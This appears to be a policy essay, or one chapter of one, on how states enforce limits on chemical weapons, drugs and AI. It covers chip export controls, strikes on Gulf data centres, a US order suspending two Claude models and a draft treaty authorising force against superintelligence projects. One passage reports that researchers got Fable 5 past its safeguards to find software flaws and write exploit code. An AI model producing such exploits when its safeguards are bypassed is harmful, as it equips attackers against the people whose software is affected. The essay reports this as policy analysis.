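Hardly any government defended the use of sarin. Russia condemned it and voted for Resolution 2118. Condemning a weapon carries almost no risk, but enforcing the ban meant risking a clash with Russia and perhaps joining a civil war that many Western voters wanted to stay out of. Most states that supported the norm had no forces to send, and the victims were not their citizens.

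The norm against chemical weapons made the 2013 bargain easier, because Russia could present disarmament as its own success. It also helped win enough votes among the OPCW's members to set up an investigating team when the Security Council could not. But fewer than half of the 193 members voted to punish Syria in 2021, even though the penalty was only the loss of its vote in the organisation. The count was 87 in favour and 15 against, and the rest abstained or did not vote.

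## Narcotics control: coercion against a trade with many producers

Nearly as many states have joined the UN drug treaties as have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the United States has enforced the drug treaties with far more determination than anyone showed in Syria. It has cut off aid, paid for herbicide spraying, blown up boats and seized a foreign president. Yet cocaine output more than quadrupled in the decade to 2024, reaching about 4,000 tonnes, according to UNRIC's *Europe, the world’s second-largest market for cocaine* (2026), a summary of the UN's latest drug report. The violators in the nuclear and chemical cases were governments that could order their own scientists to stop, whereas a government that signs the drug treaties promises to control farmers, chemists and smugglers who may not obey it.

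### Three treaties and one weak ladder

The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 limits the production and use of opium, coca, cannabis and drugs made from them to medicine and science. A 1971 convention puts similar controls on synthetic drugs such as amphetamines and LSD. A 1988 convention requires members to make trafficking and money laundering crimes, confiscate the proceeds and cooperate on extradition. Each of the three conventions has more than 180 members.

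The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), a body of thirteen experts who do not represent their governments, monitors compliance. It compares the figures that states submit on their legal drug trade and publishes a yearly report. It can visit a country only if the government agrees.

Article 14 of the 1961 convention sets out what the board can do if a country seriously endangers the treaty's aims. The board can ask the country's government for an explanation and then call on it to act. If that fails, it can alert the other members and UN bodies. As a last step, it can recommend that members stop exporting drugs to the country, importing drugs from it, or both. The board has used Article 14 against only a few states, of which Afghanistan is the best known, and has never recommended an embargo. An embargo would stop only the legal trade, leaving hospitals short of morphine without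 hindering traffickers.

### American certification

The United States created stronger penalties of its own. Under a 1986 law, drug-producing and transit countries lost aid unless the president certified each year that they had cooperated. Since 2002 the president has instead named the countries that "failed demonstrably" to meet their commitments. According to the Congressional Research Service, such a country loses certain aid from the next fiscal year, unless the president finds that the aid is "vital to the national interests of the United States". Anti-drug and humanitarian aid continue regardless.

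President Clinton decertified Colombia in 1996 and 1997, after evidence emerged that the Cali drug cartel had helped fund President Ernesto Samper's election campaign. Colombia responded with longer prison sentences and a law to seize traffickers' property. In December 1997 it lifted its constitutional ban on extraditing its own citizens, though only for future crimes. The pressure got results where Colombia's leaders could comply by passing a law, but it did not stop farmers from planting coca, the shrub used to make cocaine. By US estimates, the area planted with coca in Colombia more than doubled between 1995 and 1999.

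The United States was much gentler with Mexico than with Colombia. In February 1997 Mexico arrested the general who ran its anti-drug agency on charges of working for a trafficker. Later that month, Clinton certified Mexico as a cooperating country on the same day he decertified Colombia. Mexico was one of the largest trading partners of the United States, so punishing it would have hurt Americans too.

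The United States also punished traffickers directly. From 1995 it froze the assets of Colombian traffickers and barred Americans from dealing with their companies, and a 1999 law extended these sanctions to traffickers worldwide. Colombia has since extradited thousands of suspects. These measures broke up particular organisations, but others took over their routes. After police killed Pablo Escobar, the head of the Medellín cartel, in 1993, the Cali cartel took much of the business, and smaller groups replaced the Cali cartel a few years later.

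### Plan Colombia and the spraying study

In 2000 the two governments launched Plan Colombia, which aimed to halve drug production within six years and help the state recover territory from armed groups. The United States contributed about $10 billion over the next decade and a half. Much of it paid for helicopters, military training and aircraft that sprayed coca fields with the weedkiller glyphosate.

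Plan Colombia did better on security than on drugs. Murders and kidnappings fell, and the army weakened the FARC, the largest guerrilla group, which signed a peace deal in 2016. The US Government Accountability Office reported that coca cultivation had risen by about 15 per cent between 2000 and 2006, while UN surveys showed it falling by half, partly because the Americans had begun searching a larger area. Even with satellites and a crop that grows in the open, the US and the UN could not agree on whether the policy was working.

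Mejía, Restrepo and Rozo (2017), in *On the Effects of Enforcement on Illegal Markets*, isolated the effect of spraying by comparing coca cultivation just inside and just outside a no-spray zone in Colombia. Ecuador had complained that herbicide was drifting over the border, so in 2006 Colombia pledged not to spray within 10 kilometres of it. Farms close to either side of that line have similar soil, poverty and access to smugglers, but only those outside the zone faced spraying. The economists also compared how cultivation changed on each side after the pledge, to allow for earlier differences.

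Each additional hectare of spraying removed only an estimated 0.022 to 0.03 hectares of coca, so planes had to spray 33 to 45 hectares to remove one. In 2006, the busiest year, they sprayed about 172,000 hectares, which at that rate would have removed roughly 4,000 to 5,000 hectares of coca. Farmers had learned to save their plants by washing or pruning them right after a flight, and they replanted what they lost.

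The study covers one stretch of border, so the effect may have been larger elsewhere. But it may also overstate the benefit of spraying. If some growers moved their coca into the protected strip, the difference between the two sides would widen without any reduction in the total grown.

Spraying also harmed people who had little choice about what they grew. Rozo (2014), in *On the Unintended Consequences of Enforcement on Illegal Drug Producing Countries*, compared sprayed land with parks and indigenous territories, where the rules restricted spraying, using satellite maps from 2000 to 2010. Rozo linked spraying to worse living conditions in the areas it hit. Ecuador took Colombia to the International Court of Justice over the spraying, and Colombia paid it $15 million in 2013 to settle the case. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed glyphosate as probably carcinogenic,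 and Colombia stopped the flights.

The timing of changes in Colombia's coca cultivation supports the case for spraying less than it seems to. Supporters point out that cultivation fell to 48,000 hectares by 2013, on UN figures, and rose sharply after the flights ended, reaching 171,000 hectares by 2017. But Colombia had also expanded manual eradication and raids on drug laboratories before 2013, and coca was already spreading again in 2014, before the flights ended. Mejia, Prem and Vargas (2019), in *Good Incentives, Bad Timing*, attribute part of the increase to a government announcement during the peace talks that it would pay coca farmers to switch to other crops. The announcement came long before the government could make the payments, which gave other farmers a reason to plant coca and qualify.

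### Displacement

When enforcement raises the risk of producing drugs in one place, production tends to move somewhere else. In the mid-1990s most of the world's coca grew in Peru, and pilots flew the half-processed product to Colombia. Peru's air force, with American help, began shooting the planes down. Peruvian farmers could no longer sell their leaf at a good price and abandoned many of their fields, so Colombian traffickers had coca planted closer to home. By US estimates, the fields moved like this:

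| Country | Hectares of coca in 1995 | Hectares of coca in 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Peru | 115,300 | 38,700 |
| Bolivia | 48,600 | 21,800 |
| Colombia | 50,900 | 122,500 |
| Total | 214,800 | 183,000 |

The total fell by about 15 per cent, so displacement offset only part of the reductions. But Peru had cut its coca by two-thirds, so counting only Peru would greatly overstate the overall decline. After 2000, when the pressure was on Colombia, cultivation in Peru grew again.

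Coca growing and trafficking also shift within Colombia and along the trade routes. *Cultivos de hoja de coca alcanzaron 261.000 hectáreas* (Murcia, 2026) reports that coca cultivation in the Pacific region grew by 14 per cent in 2024, four times the national rate. Zohar's summary of the UN's 2026 figures describes traffickers expanding into Africa and Asia to sell their surplus. A group of UN human rights experts, quoted in Transform's *Four takeaways from this year's World Drug Report* (2026), blames militarised enforcement for "displacement, adaptation, and escalating violence". Transform campaigns for legal regulation of drugs, but the cultivation figures support the experts' claim about displacement.

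### Colombia decertified again

In September 2025 President Trump decertified Colombia, the first US decertification of the country since 1997. According to Fortune (2025), he offered to reconsider if the government took "more aggressive action to eradicate coca". The next month Washington put President Gustavo Petro on a financial sanctions list. Petro blamed UN estimates of cocaine output for helping Trump's case and disputed the UN's method. That dispute delayed the UN's survey of the 2024 coca crop by 18 months, according to *Colombian government reconciles with the UN, publishes 2024 report on illicit crops* (Parada Lugo, 2026). The survey put the crop at 261,000 hectares, up 3.5 per cent on 2023, the slowest growth in four years.

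A much more willing president, Abelardo de la Espriella, took office in August 2026. His government soon repealed the decree that banned aerial spraying, though conditions set by the Constitutional Court still apply (El Espectador, *Gobierno De la Espriella tumba decreto que prohibía la aspersión aérea*, 2026). De la Espriella promised the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, that spraying would resume. Within days a judge in the Amazon province of Putumayo halted the first test over its health and environmental risks (Alsema, *Judge suspends Colombia's aerial fumigation pilot*, 2026). The test would have covered 10 square kilometres, less than half a per cent of the country's coca. In November a court extended the suspension for up to four months (Mendoza, *Colombia Court Keeps Coca Spraying Paused*, 2026).

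*Descertificación de Colombia por EE. UU. se mantiene excepción* (Ceballos, 2026) reports that Trump kept Colombia decertified in September 2026 anyway, blaming Petro's government, but used a waiver to keep aid flowing. A government has little reason to comply if the penalty takes away little aid or stays in place after a change of policy. *Jennifer Scotland comments on the US decertification of Colombia*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, calls decertification outdated and warns that it may alienate allies.

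### The Taliban's opium bans

The sharpest falls in drug cultivation came from a government that most of the world refused to recognise. In July 2000 the Taliban, who controlled most of Afghanistan, banned farmers from growing opium poppies. They ordered local officials and village elders to enforce the ban, and jailed farmers who resisted. In April 2022, eight months after returning to power, they banned the crop again. UN surveys show what followed:

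| Harvest | Hectares of poppies | Tonnes of opium | Who governed most of Afghanistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 82,000 | 3,276 | Taliban, before the first ban took effect |
| 2001 | 8,000 | 185 | Taliban, under the first ban |
| 2002 | 74,000 | 3,400 | New government after the US-led invasion |
| 2022 | 233,000 | 6,200 | Taliban, who let farmers finish the harvest |
| 2023 | 10,800 | 333 | Taliban, under the second ban |
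| 2025 | 10,200 | 296 | Taliban, under the second ban |

Between the two bans, the United States spent about $9 billion fighting drugs in Afghanistan, but the poppy crop reached a record 328,000 hectares in 2017. The Taliban had far more success with far less money because they controlled the countryside and did not face elections.

The bans succeeded at farmers' expense. In 2000 many had promised to repay debts in opium, and some sold land or animals when they could not. After the second ban, farmers' income from selling opium fell from about $1.36 billion to $110 million in a year. Wheat, which many planted instead, earned them much less. Richer landowners who had stored opium profited when prices rose. In May 2024 villagers in the north-eastern province of Badakhshan fought the teams sent to destroy their poppies, and several people died.

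It is unclear how much foreign pressure influenced either ban. The Taliban wanted diplomatic recognition and sanctions relief both times, but they also had religious reasons, and some critics suspected them in 2000 of trying to raise the value of their opium stocks. The bans earned them little credit abroad. In September 2025 Afghanistan was on the same list of failures as Colombia, and was the only one of the five listed countries without a waiver. *Presidential Determination on Major Drug Transit or Major Illicit Drug Producing Countries* (Trump, 2025) gives drug stockpiles and continuing production among the grounds.

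Even this degree of control did not end the trade. Afghan traders had large stocks to sell, methamphetamine was still leaving the country, and in 2023 Myanmar overtook Afghanistan as the largest source of opium.

### Boat strikes and the capture of Maduro

In September 2025 the United States began killing people it suspected of smuggling drugs by sea. Previously, its coast guard would have stopped the boats and arrested the crews. The strike of 30 November 2026 was the 73rd the United States had disclosed, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). Rios, Schmitz and Stiles (2026), in *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249*, count at least 81 destroyed vessels. The military has published little evidence about who was on board or what the boats were carrying.

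The Trump administration argues that the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels, some of which it has designated as terrorist organisations, and may therefore kill their members. Many lawyers reject this, arguing that smuggling cocaine is a crime but not an armed attack, so the crews are civilian suspects with a right to a trial. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called the strikes unlawful. The first operation drew particular criticism because American forces fired again and killed two survivors clinging to the wreck. The legal dispute was still going on in December 2026, according to *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder, 2026).

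On 3 January 2026 the United States went much further, bombing targets in and around Caracas while its troops seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York to face drug-trafficking charges. Venezuelan officials said about 100 people had died. The administration called the raid a law enforcement operation with military support. But the Security Council had not authorised it and Venezuela had not attacked the United States, so it is very hard to reconcile with the UN Charter. Maduro's lawyers could also argue that a serving head of state is immune from foreign courts, though Washington said he had stolen the 2024 election and was not the legitimate president.

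Drugs were probably only part of the motive. Venezuela grows little coca and is mainly a transit route, and Trump spoke openly about wanting access to its oil. In September 2026 Trump took Venezuela off the list of countries that had "failed demonstrably" to fight drugs, citing growing cooperation. *US maintains Colombia “failed demonstrably” in fighting drugs* (Collins and Alsema, 2026) reports that the only example given of this cooperation was the killing of one minor gang leader. It quotes Adam Isacson, a security analyst in Washington, who wondered what Colombian soldiers who had lost comrades fighting traffickers would think of it.

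Nobody can yet say whether the strikes have reduced the supply of cocaine, because the latest UN production figures are for 2024. If each of the 81 vessels carried two tonnes of cocaine, the strikes destroyed about 160 tonnes in fifteen months. That looks small compared with the 2,275 tonnes that police and customs officers seized worldwide in 2023, according to ReliefWeb, a UN information service. The strikes may also deter other crews, but smugglers can switch to shipping containers, which carry far more and which navies won't sink.

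### Cheap entry and strong demand

Demand for cocaine has grown along with supply. The number of users rose from 17 million to 25 million in the ten years to 2023. Zohar notes that purity has been rising and prices falling in many markets, the opposite of what successful enforcement would produce.

The economics of the trade explain much of this. Coca needs only a hillside, cheap labour and some common chemicals, so a trafficker who loses a field can soon pay for another. The leaf accounts for only about 1 per cent of what American users pay for cocaine. If eradication doubled the price of leaf and traffickers passed on the whole increase, the street price would rise by about 1 per cent.

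Arrests and seizures closer to the customer raise prices more, but they can also make the trade more attractive to those who remain in it. If enforcement raises the price by 10 per cent and users buy 5 per cent less, their total spending rises by 4.5 per cent, and that money goes to the traffickers who escaped. They spend some of it on bribes and weapons, which weaken the governments meant to enforce the ban.

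American threats could also fail to reach the farmers who decided whether to plant. A Colombian president could lose aid or a visa, but a farmer in Putumayo had neither to lose and still needed an income. The Taliban could threaten farmers directly. To do the same, the United States would have had to govern the land, which it tried and failed to do in Afghanistan. Frontier AI still depends on a few chip factories, but cheaper training could make it more like coca, which has many producers, than uranium.

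## Chip export controls and the Gulf data centre strikes: coercion that AI has already met

Only a few companies can make the chips that train frontier AI. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all of them. TSMC relies on machines that print tiny circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds. Since 2022 the United States has used export controls on this narrow supply to hold back China's AI industry. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit data centres in the Gulf, and in June the United States made an American company withdraw two AI models. Neither government was enforcing an agreed limit on AI, but their actions are the best direct evidence so far of how the AI industry reacts to coercion.

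### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which products need an export licence. For AI chips, it relies mainly on a score called total processing performance, which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The strictest controls start at a score of 4,800. Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip, can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800.

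American law also covers many chips made abroad. A foreign company that makes an advanced chip with American software or machines needs an American licence to sell it to China. TSMC could not easily run its factories without American equipment, so it has strong reasons to obey. Washington needed more help to control chipmaking machines, and in 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments introduced their own controls.

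The United States is therefore mainly threatening suppliers, which would lose more by defying it than by giving up Chinese customers. The controls are closer to what Schelling called brute force than to coercion of China, because they withhold the chips whatever Beijing decides.

### From October 2022 to November 2026

BIS issued the first broad controls in October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower chip-to-chip connections, which it could still legally sell to China. BIS restricted those chips too a year later. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, BIS also added more kinds of chipmaking machines and extended the equipment rules to 21 other countries under a US arms embargo.

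In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025) says the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying buyers who accepted security conditions. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

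That announcement left companies unsure which older restrictions still applied. Quartz (2026) describes concern that Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licences. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that a 2023 licence requirement still covered Chinese-owned companies wherever they operated, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

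Meanwhile the administration had made it easier to sell some chips to China directly. Until January 2026, BIS by default refused licences for chips like Nvidia's H200. It then began to consider applications case by case if the seller could show that American buyers had enough chips and that an independent American laboratory had tested the product, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) explains.

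Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule of 19 November 2026, which deals with Chinese companies that rent chips abroad and use them over the internet. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million points of total processing performance. That is about 760 H100s, far fewer than the 10,000 or more that a frontier training run may need. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work across several buildings. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on.

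Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have ninety days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This part of the rule is compellence, with a deadline and a fairly clear demand. Its targets are mostly companies in countries friendly to the United States. The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

American officials disagree about how much pressure to apply. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed its release. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. In January, BIS had argued for selling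 the H200.

### Advantage over a rival

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The Trump administration has changed the method more than the aim. When it allowed H200 sales, a senior official said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). In announcing the November rule, the administration described the United States as the global leader in advanced computing and promised to spread American technology for commercial use while protecting national security.

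The controls restrict China without limiting what American companies may train, and they set no conditions that China could meet to have them lifted. China therefore gains little by restraining its AI companies and a lot by building its own chip industry. States enforcing an AI limit could use the same suppliers, but they would need to offer chips to countries that complied. After four years of controls meant to preserve an American lead, China would have reason to doubt that offer.

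### Effect and evasion

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. It is hard to say how much of this lag comes from the controls, because American companies also started earlier and have far more money.

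Chinese companies have got round the controls in several ways, some of them legal. DeepSeek trained V3, the basis for its R1 model, on 2,048 H800s, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rules. Other companies rented chips in South-East Asia, and smugglers brought more into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle figure of 140,000. That many would be enough for a frontier training run if one buyer had them all, but smugglers sell them in smaller lots to many customers. An enforcer this unsure of how many chips are missing also cannot be confident that nobody has built a secret cluster.

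TSMC itself has been a source of leaks. The Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million pieces of silicon for AI chips that ended up with Huawei, China's leading chip designer. This apparently happened because the company that ordered them concealed the real customer. TSMC had a strong reason to avoid the mistake, since it risked a large American fine.

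Controls on hardware also do not stop developers from copying some of a rival's progress, which they can do without having its chips. In distillation, they send a rival's model a huge number of questions and train their own model on the answers. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of distilling them.

### China's countermeasures

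China had leverage of its own through materials that few other countries supply. It refines roughly 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, metals that chips and data centres need, according to Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* (2026). From 2023 it restricted exports of gallium, germanium and other materials used in electronics.

The sharpest exchange came in the autumn of 2025. On 29 September the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it, which threatened thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. Ten days later China announced worldwide controls on rare earths. Both sides backed down after President Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025), China suspended the new controls and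 agreed to license exports of rare earths and several other materials to American users. In return, the United States suspended its ownership rule for a year, until 9 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

China made the United States, the stronger military power, withdraw a measure within six weeks. South Korea and Taiwan had no comparable way to hurt the United States when it pressed them over their nuclear weapons programmes in the 1970s. Any coalition that tried to enforce an AI limit on China by withholding chips would have to be ready to do without Chinese materials, perhaps for years, while it built refineries elsewhere.

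China has also tried to reduce its reliance on American chips. In 2025 its regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that the US government had just agreed to let Nvidia sell them. Huawei's chips are less capable and harder to make in large numbers, but every data centre that switches to them reduces American leverage.

### The order to withdraw two models

The United States moved much faster against a company on its own territory. On Tuesday 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted organisations working on cyber defence. That Friday afternoon the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched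 off both models for everyone, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the company did this within hours, and it was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the method could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and that weaker models could find them too. One of the models it tested was Kimi K2.7, which is made by the Chinese company Moonshot and so could not be restricted by an order to an American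 company.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, and the government lifted the order on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 came back only for approved American organisations, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable new models for testing.

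The legal basis was weak. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company in private that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce had often used such letters to stop chip sales to China, but never so broadly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether responding to a foreigner's prompt counts as an export, because the user never receives the model's weights. Anthropic obeyed the order although it thought it was a mistake. A company whose staff and assets are in the United States has little choice, since wilfully breaking export law is punishable by up to twenty years in prison.

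Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request and waited until July for approval to release it widely. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the threat of another order has made a nominally voluntary review compulsory.

So a government can halt the use of a frontier model in an afternoon if the developer is under its jurisdiction and controls the servers that run the model. The order did not test whether Washington would stop a training run. It would have achieved little if Anthropic had published the weights, because anyone with a copy could have kept using the model. The government's motives were also in dispute. The Pentagon had been fighting Anthropic over a contract since February, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order.

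Balents (2026) reports in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* that European officials took even this short suspension as a warning about depending on American AI, and that some customers reportedly turned to Chinese models. The U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) similarly warned that unpredictable controls would push users towards Chinese open-weight models. A government that restrains only its own companies drives customers to foreign rivals, which is a reason both to want an international limit and to doubt that a government would keep to a limit alone.

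### The attacks on Gulf data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their war on Iran, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud computing company. In Bahrain, debris from a downed drone damaged a third, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. The attacks damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire-fighting systems caused more damage. In April AWS lost a second group of sites in Bahrain, which took its whole operation there offline.

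The damage lasted much longer than AWS had planned for. Cloud companies divide each region into separate zones so that customers can carry on if one fails, but in Bahrain the destruction spread across several zones. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover any data held only in Bahrain or in one of its three Emirati zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). It was still trying to restore the other two Emirati zones, and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. Most customers had resumed work in other countries, using backups or data they could still reach, according to *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (Geo News, 2026).

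About a month after the first strikes, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta, Nvidia and other American companies as possible targets in the Gulf. It then threatened Stargate UAE, a $30 billion AI data centre, but did not attack it. A ceasefire followed in April, so it is impossible to tell whether Iran was deterred, lacked the means or ran out of time.

Governments have responded mainly by considering how to protect data centres. The Emirates are considering building them underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Balents thinks the United States should design AI data centres to be as resilient as its planned missile defences, and finds that it has not yet done so. Washington has also approved sales of advanced chips to Saudi and Emirati companies, which puts more of the computing power it tightly controls within range of Iranian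 drones.

Iran did not strike the data centres to enforce a limit on AI. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. That is a claim about the laws of war, under which a civilian building can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action. Iran did not ask the Emirates or Bahrain to stop training AI, and a promise to stop would not have spared the buildings. Iran was already at war and firing at bases, ports and cities across the region, so hitting a data centre added little to the risks it faced, whereas a state that bombed one in peacetime to enforce an AI limit would be starting a conflict.

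The attacks are more useful as evidence of how vulnerable data centres are. Cheap drones put large commercial sites out of action for more than six months without destroying every chip. But ordinary cloud customers could move their work because each needed only a small share of another site's capacity. The developer of a frontier model would find that harder. Anthropic's main training site in Indiana, which Amazon built, runs the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors, according to estimates described by Help Net Security. Few other places could take over that much work at short notice.

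## A proposed treaty that authorises force against superintelligence projects

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in TIME that states should halt all large AI training runs worldwide and indefinitely. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large computing cluster, other states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted allied nuclear powers to announce that they would accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. He expects a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods to kill everyone on Earth, and if he is right, the risk of a nuclear exchange is the smaller danger.

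Some critics took this as a call for violence, or for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky replied within two days that he meant lawful force, with states using conventional weapons to uphold a treaty. In a later essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he wrote that the force should be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided", and that attacks by individuals would achieve nothing because other companies would buy the chips and carry on. But he conceded that most treaties bind only the states that sign them, and that declaring an intent to strike a non-signatory would be extraordinary.

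### The draft agreement

MIRI has since published a treaty text. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out fifteen articles with commentary. Barnett is one of the four authors. They define superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Their limits apply to computing power:

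| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an older model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Cluster with the power of more than 16 H100 chips | Must be in a registered, monitored facility within 120 days |

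These limits are strict. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. But if algorithms improve at the low rate that Barnett cites, which cuts the compute needed to a third each year, after four years the same sixteen chips could do in nine days what had taken two years. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training.

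An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, governs the agreement. It acts only by consensus, and either member can veto decisions of the technical body that coordinates inspections. Other states can join the agreement, but they get no vote unless the council admits them.

Parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines to make them, to states that stay out of the treaty, though those states could still rent monitored computing power. Unlike current American export controls, the treaty would give states a way to earn access by complying. A party that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment.

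A one-year waiting period for withdrawal may be too long, because a party that saw a non-party catching up might break the agreement instead of waiting to leave it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months, because the fastest builder of a frontier data centre finished one in about that time.

### How Article XII works

Article XII of the draft lets a party take Protective Actions if it has "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is working towards superintelligence in breach of the limits, or intends to do so imminently. The party judges the evidence itself and does not need the council's permission.

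The draft treaty defines any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. An accuser therefore has to show that a training run was too large, but doesn't have to prove its purpose. This avoids the kind of argument over intentions that governments had about Iran's uranium enrichment, but it would also treat a company that exceeded the limits by mistake as if it had been trying to build superintelligence.

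The party must first try other measures, such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It can skip them in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and many cases would probably qualify. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours at the processing speed that Scher and colleagues assume for the sixteen chips. The draft's dispute procedure gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. Crossing that threshold would not by itself produce a superintelligence, and a run a hundred times larger would take the same 10,000 chips nearly four months. But nobody knows how large a run would be dangerous, so a frightened government could always say it had no time for sanctions.

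Protective Actions can include cyber sabotage, seizing chips, and military attacks on AI hardware. All the listed targets are equipment or facilities, though the list is not exhaustive. Israel's strikes on Iran in June 2025, which the paper cites as a precedent, also killed scientists. The attacker must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which gives it wide discretion.

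Article XII forbids using an AI violation as a pretext for regime change, taking territory or resources, or broader military aims. The invasion of Iraq would have failed that test, and so would the war on Iran that began three months after the draft came out.

The attacker must also publish a statement, at the start or as soon as security allows, that explains the purpose of the action, identifies the activities and assets it targets, sets the conditions for stopping, and promises to stop once they are met. Saddam Hussein never received a believable promise of that kind. The action must end when the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has stopped, when the target verifiably gives up or destroys its chips, or when the attacker itself decides the threat has passed.

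Other parties promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation or answer it with reprisals or sanctions. If the target is a party, it has made the same promise, but a government whose data centre had just been bombed might not keep it. Afterwards the council reviews whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. If it finds otherwise, the council can impose extra monitoring on the attacker, make it give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions against it.

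Article XII permits force but does not require it. Article I requires parties only to assist "or not impede" reasonable measures against states outside the agreement. The treaty would make a strike diplomatically easier for a government that had already decided on one, but it would do little to make a reluctant government act.

### The version that accompanied the book

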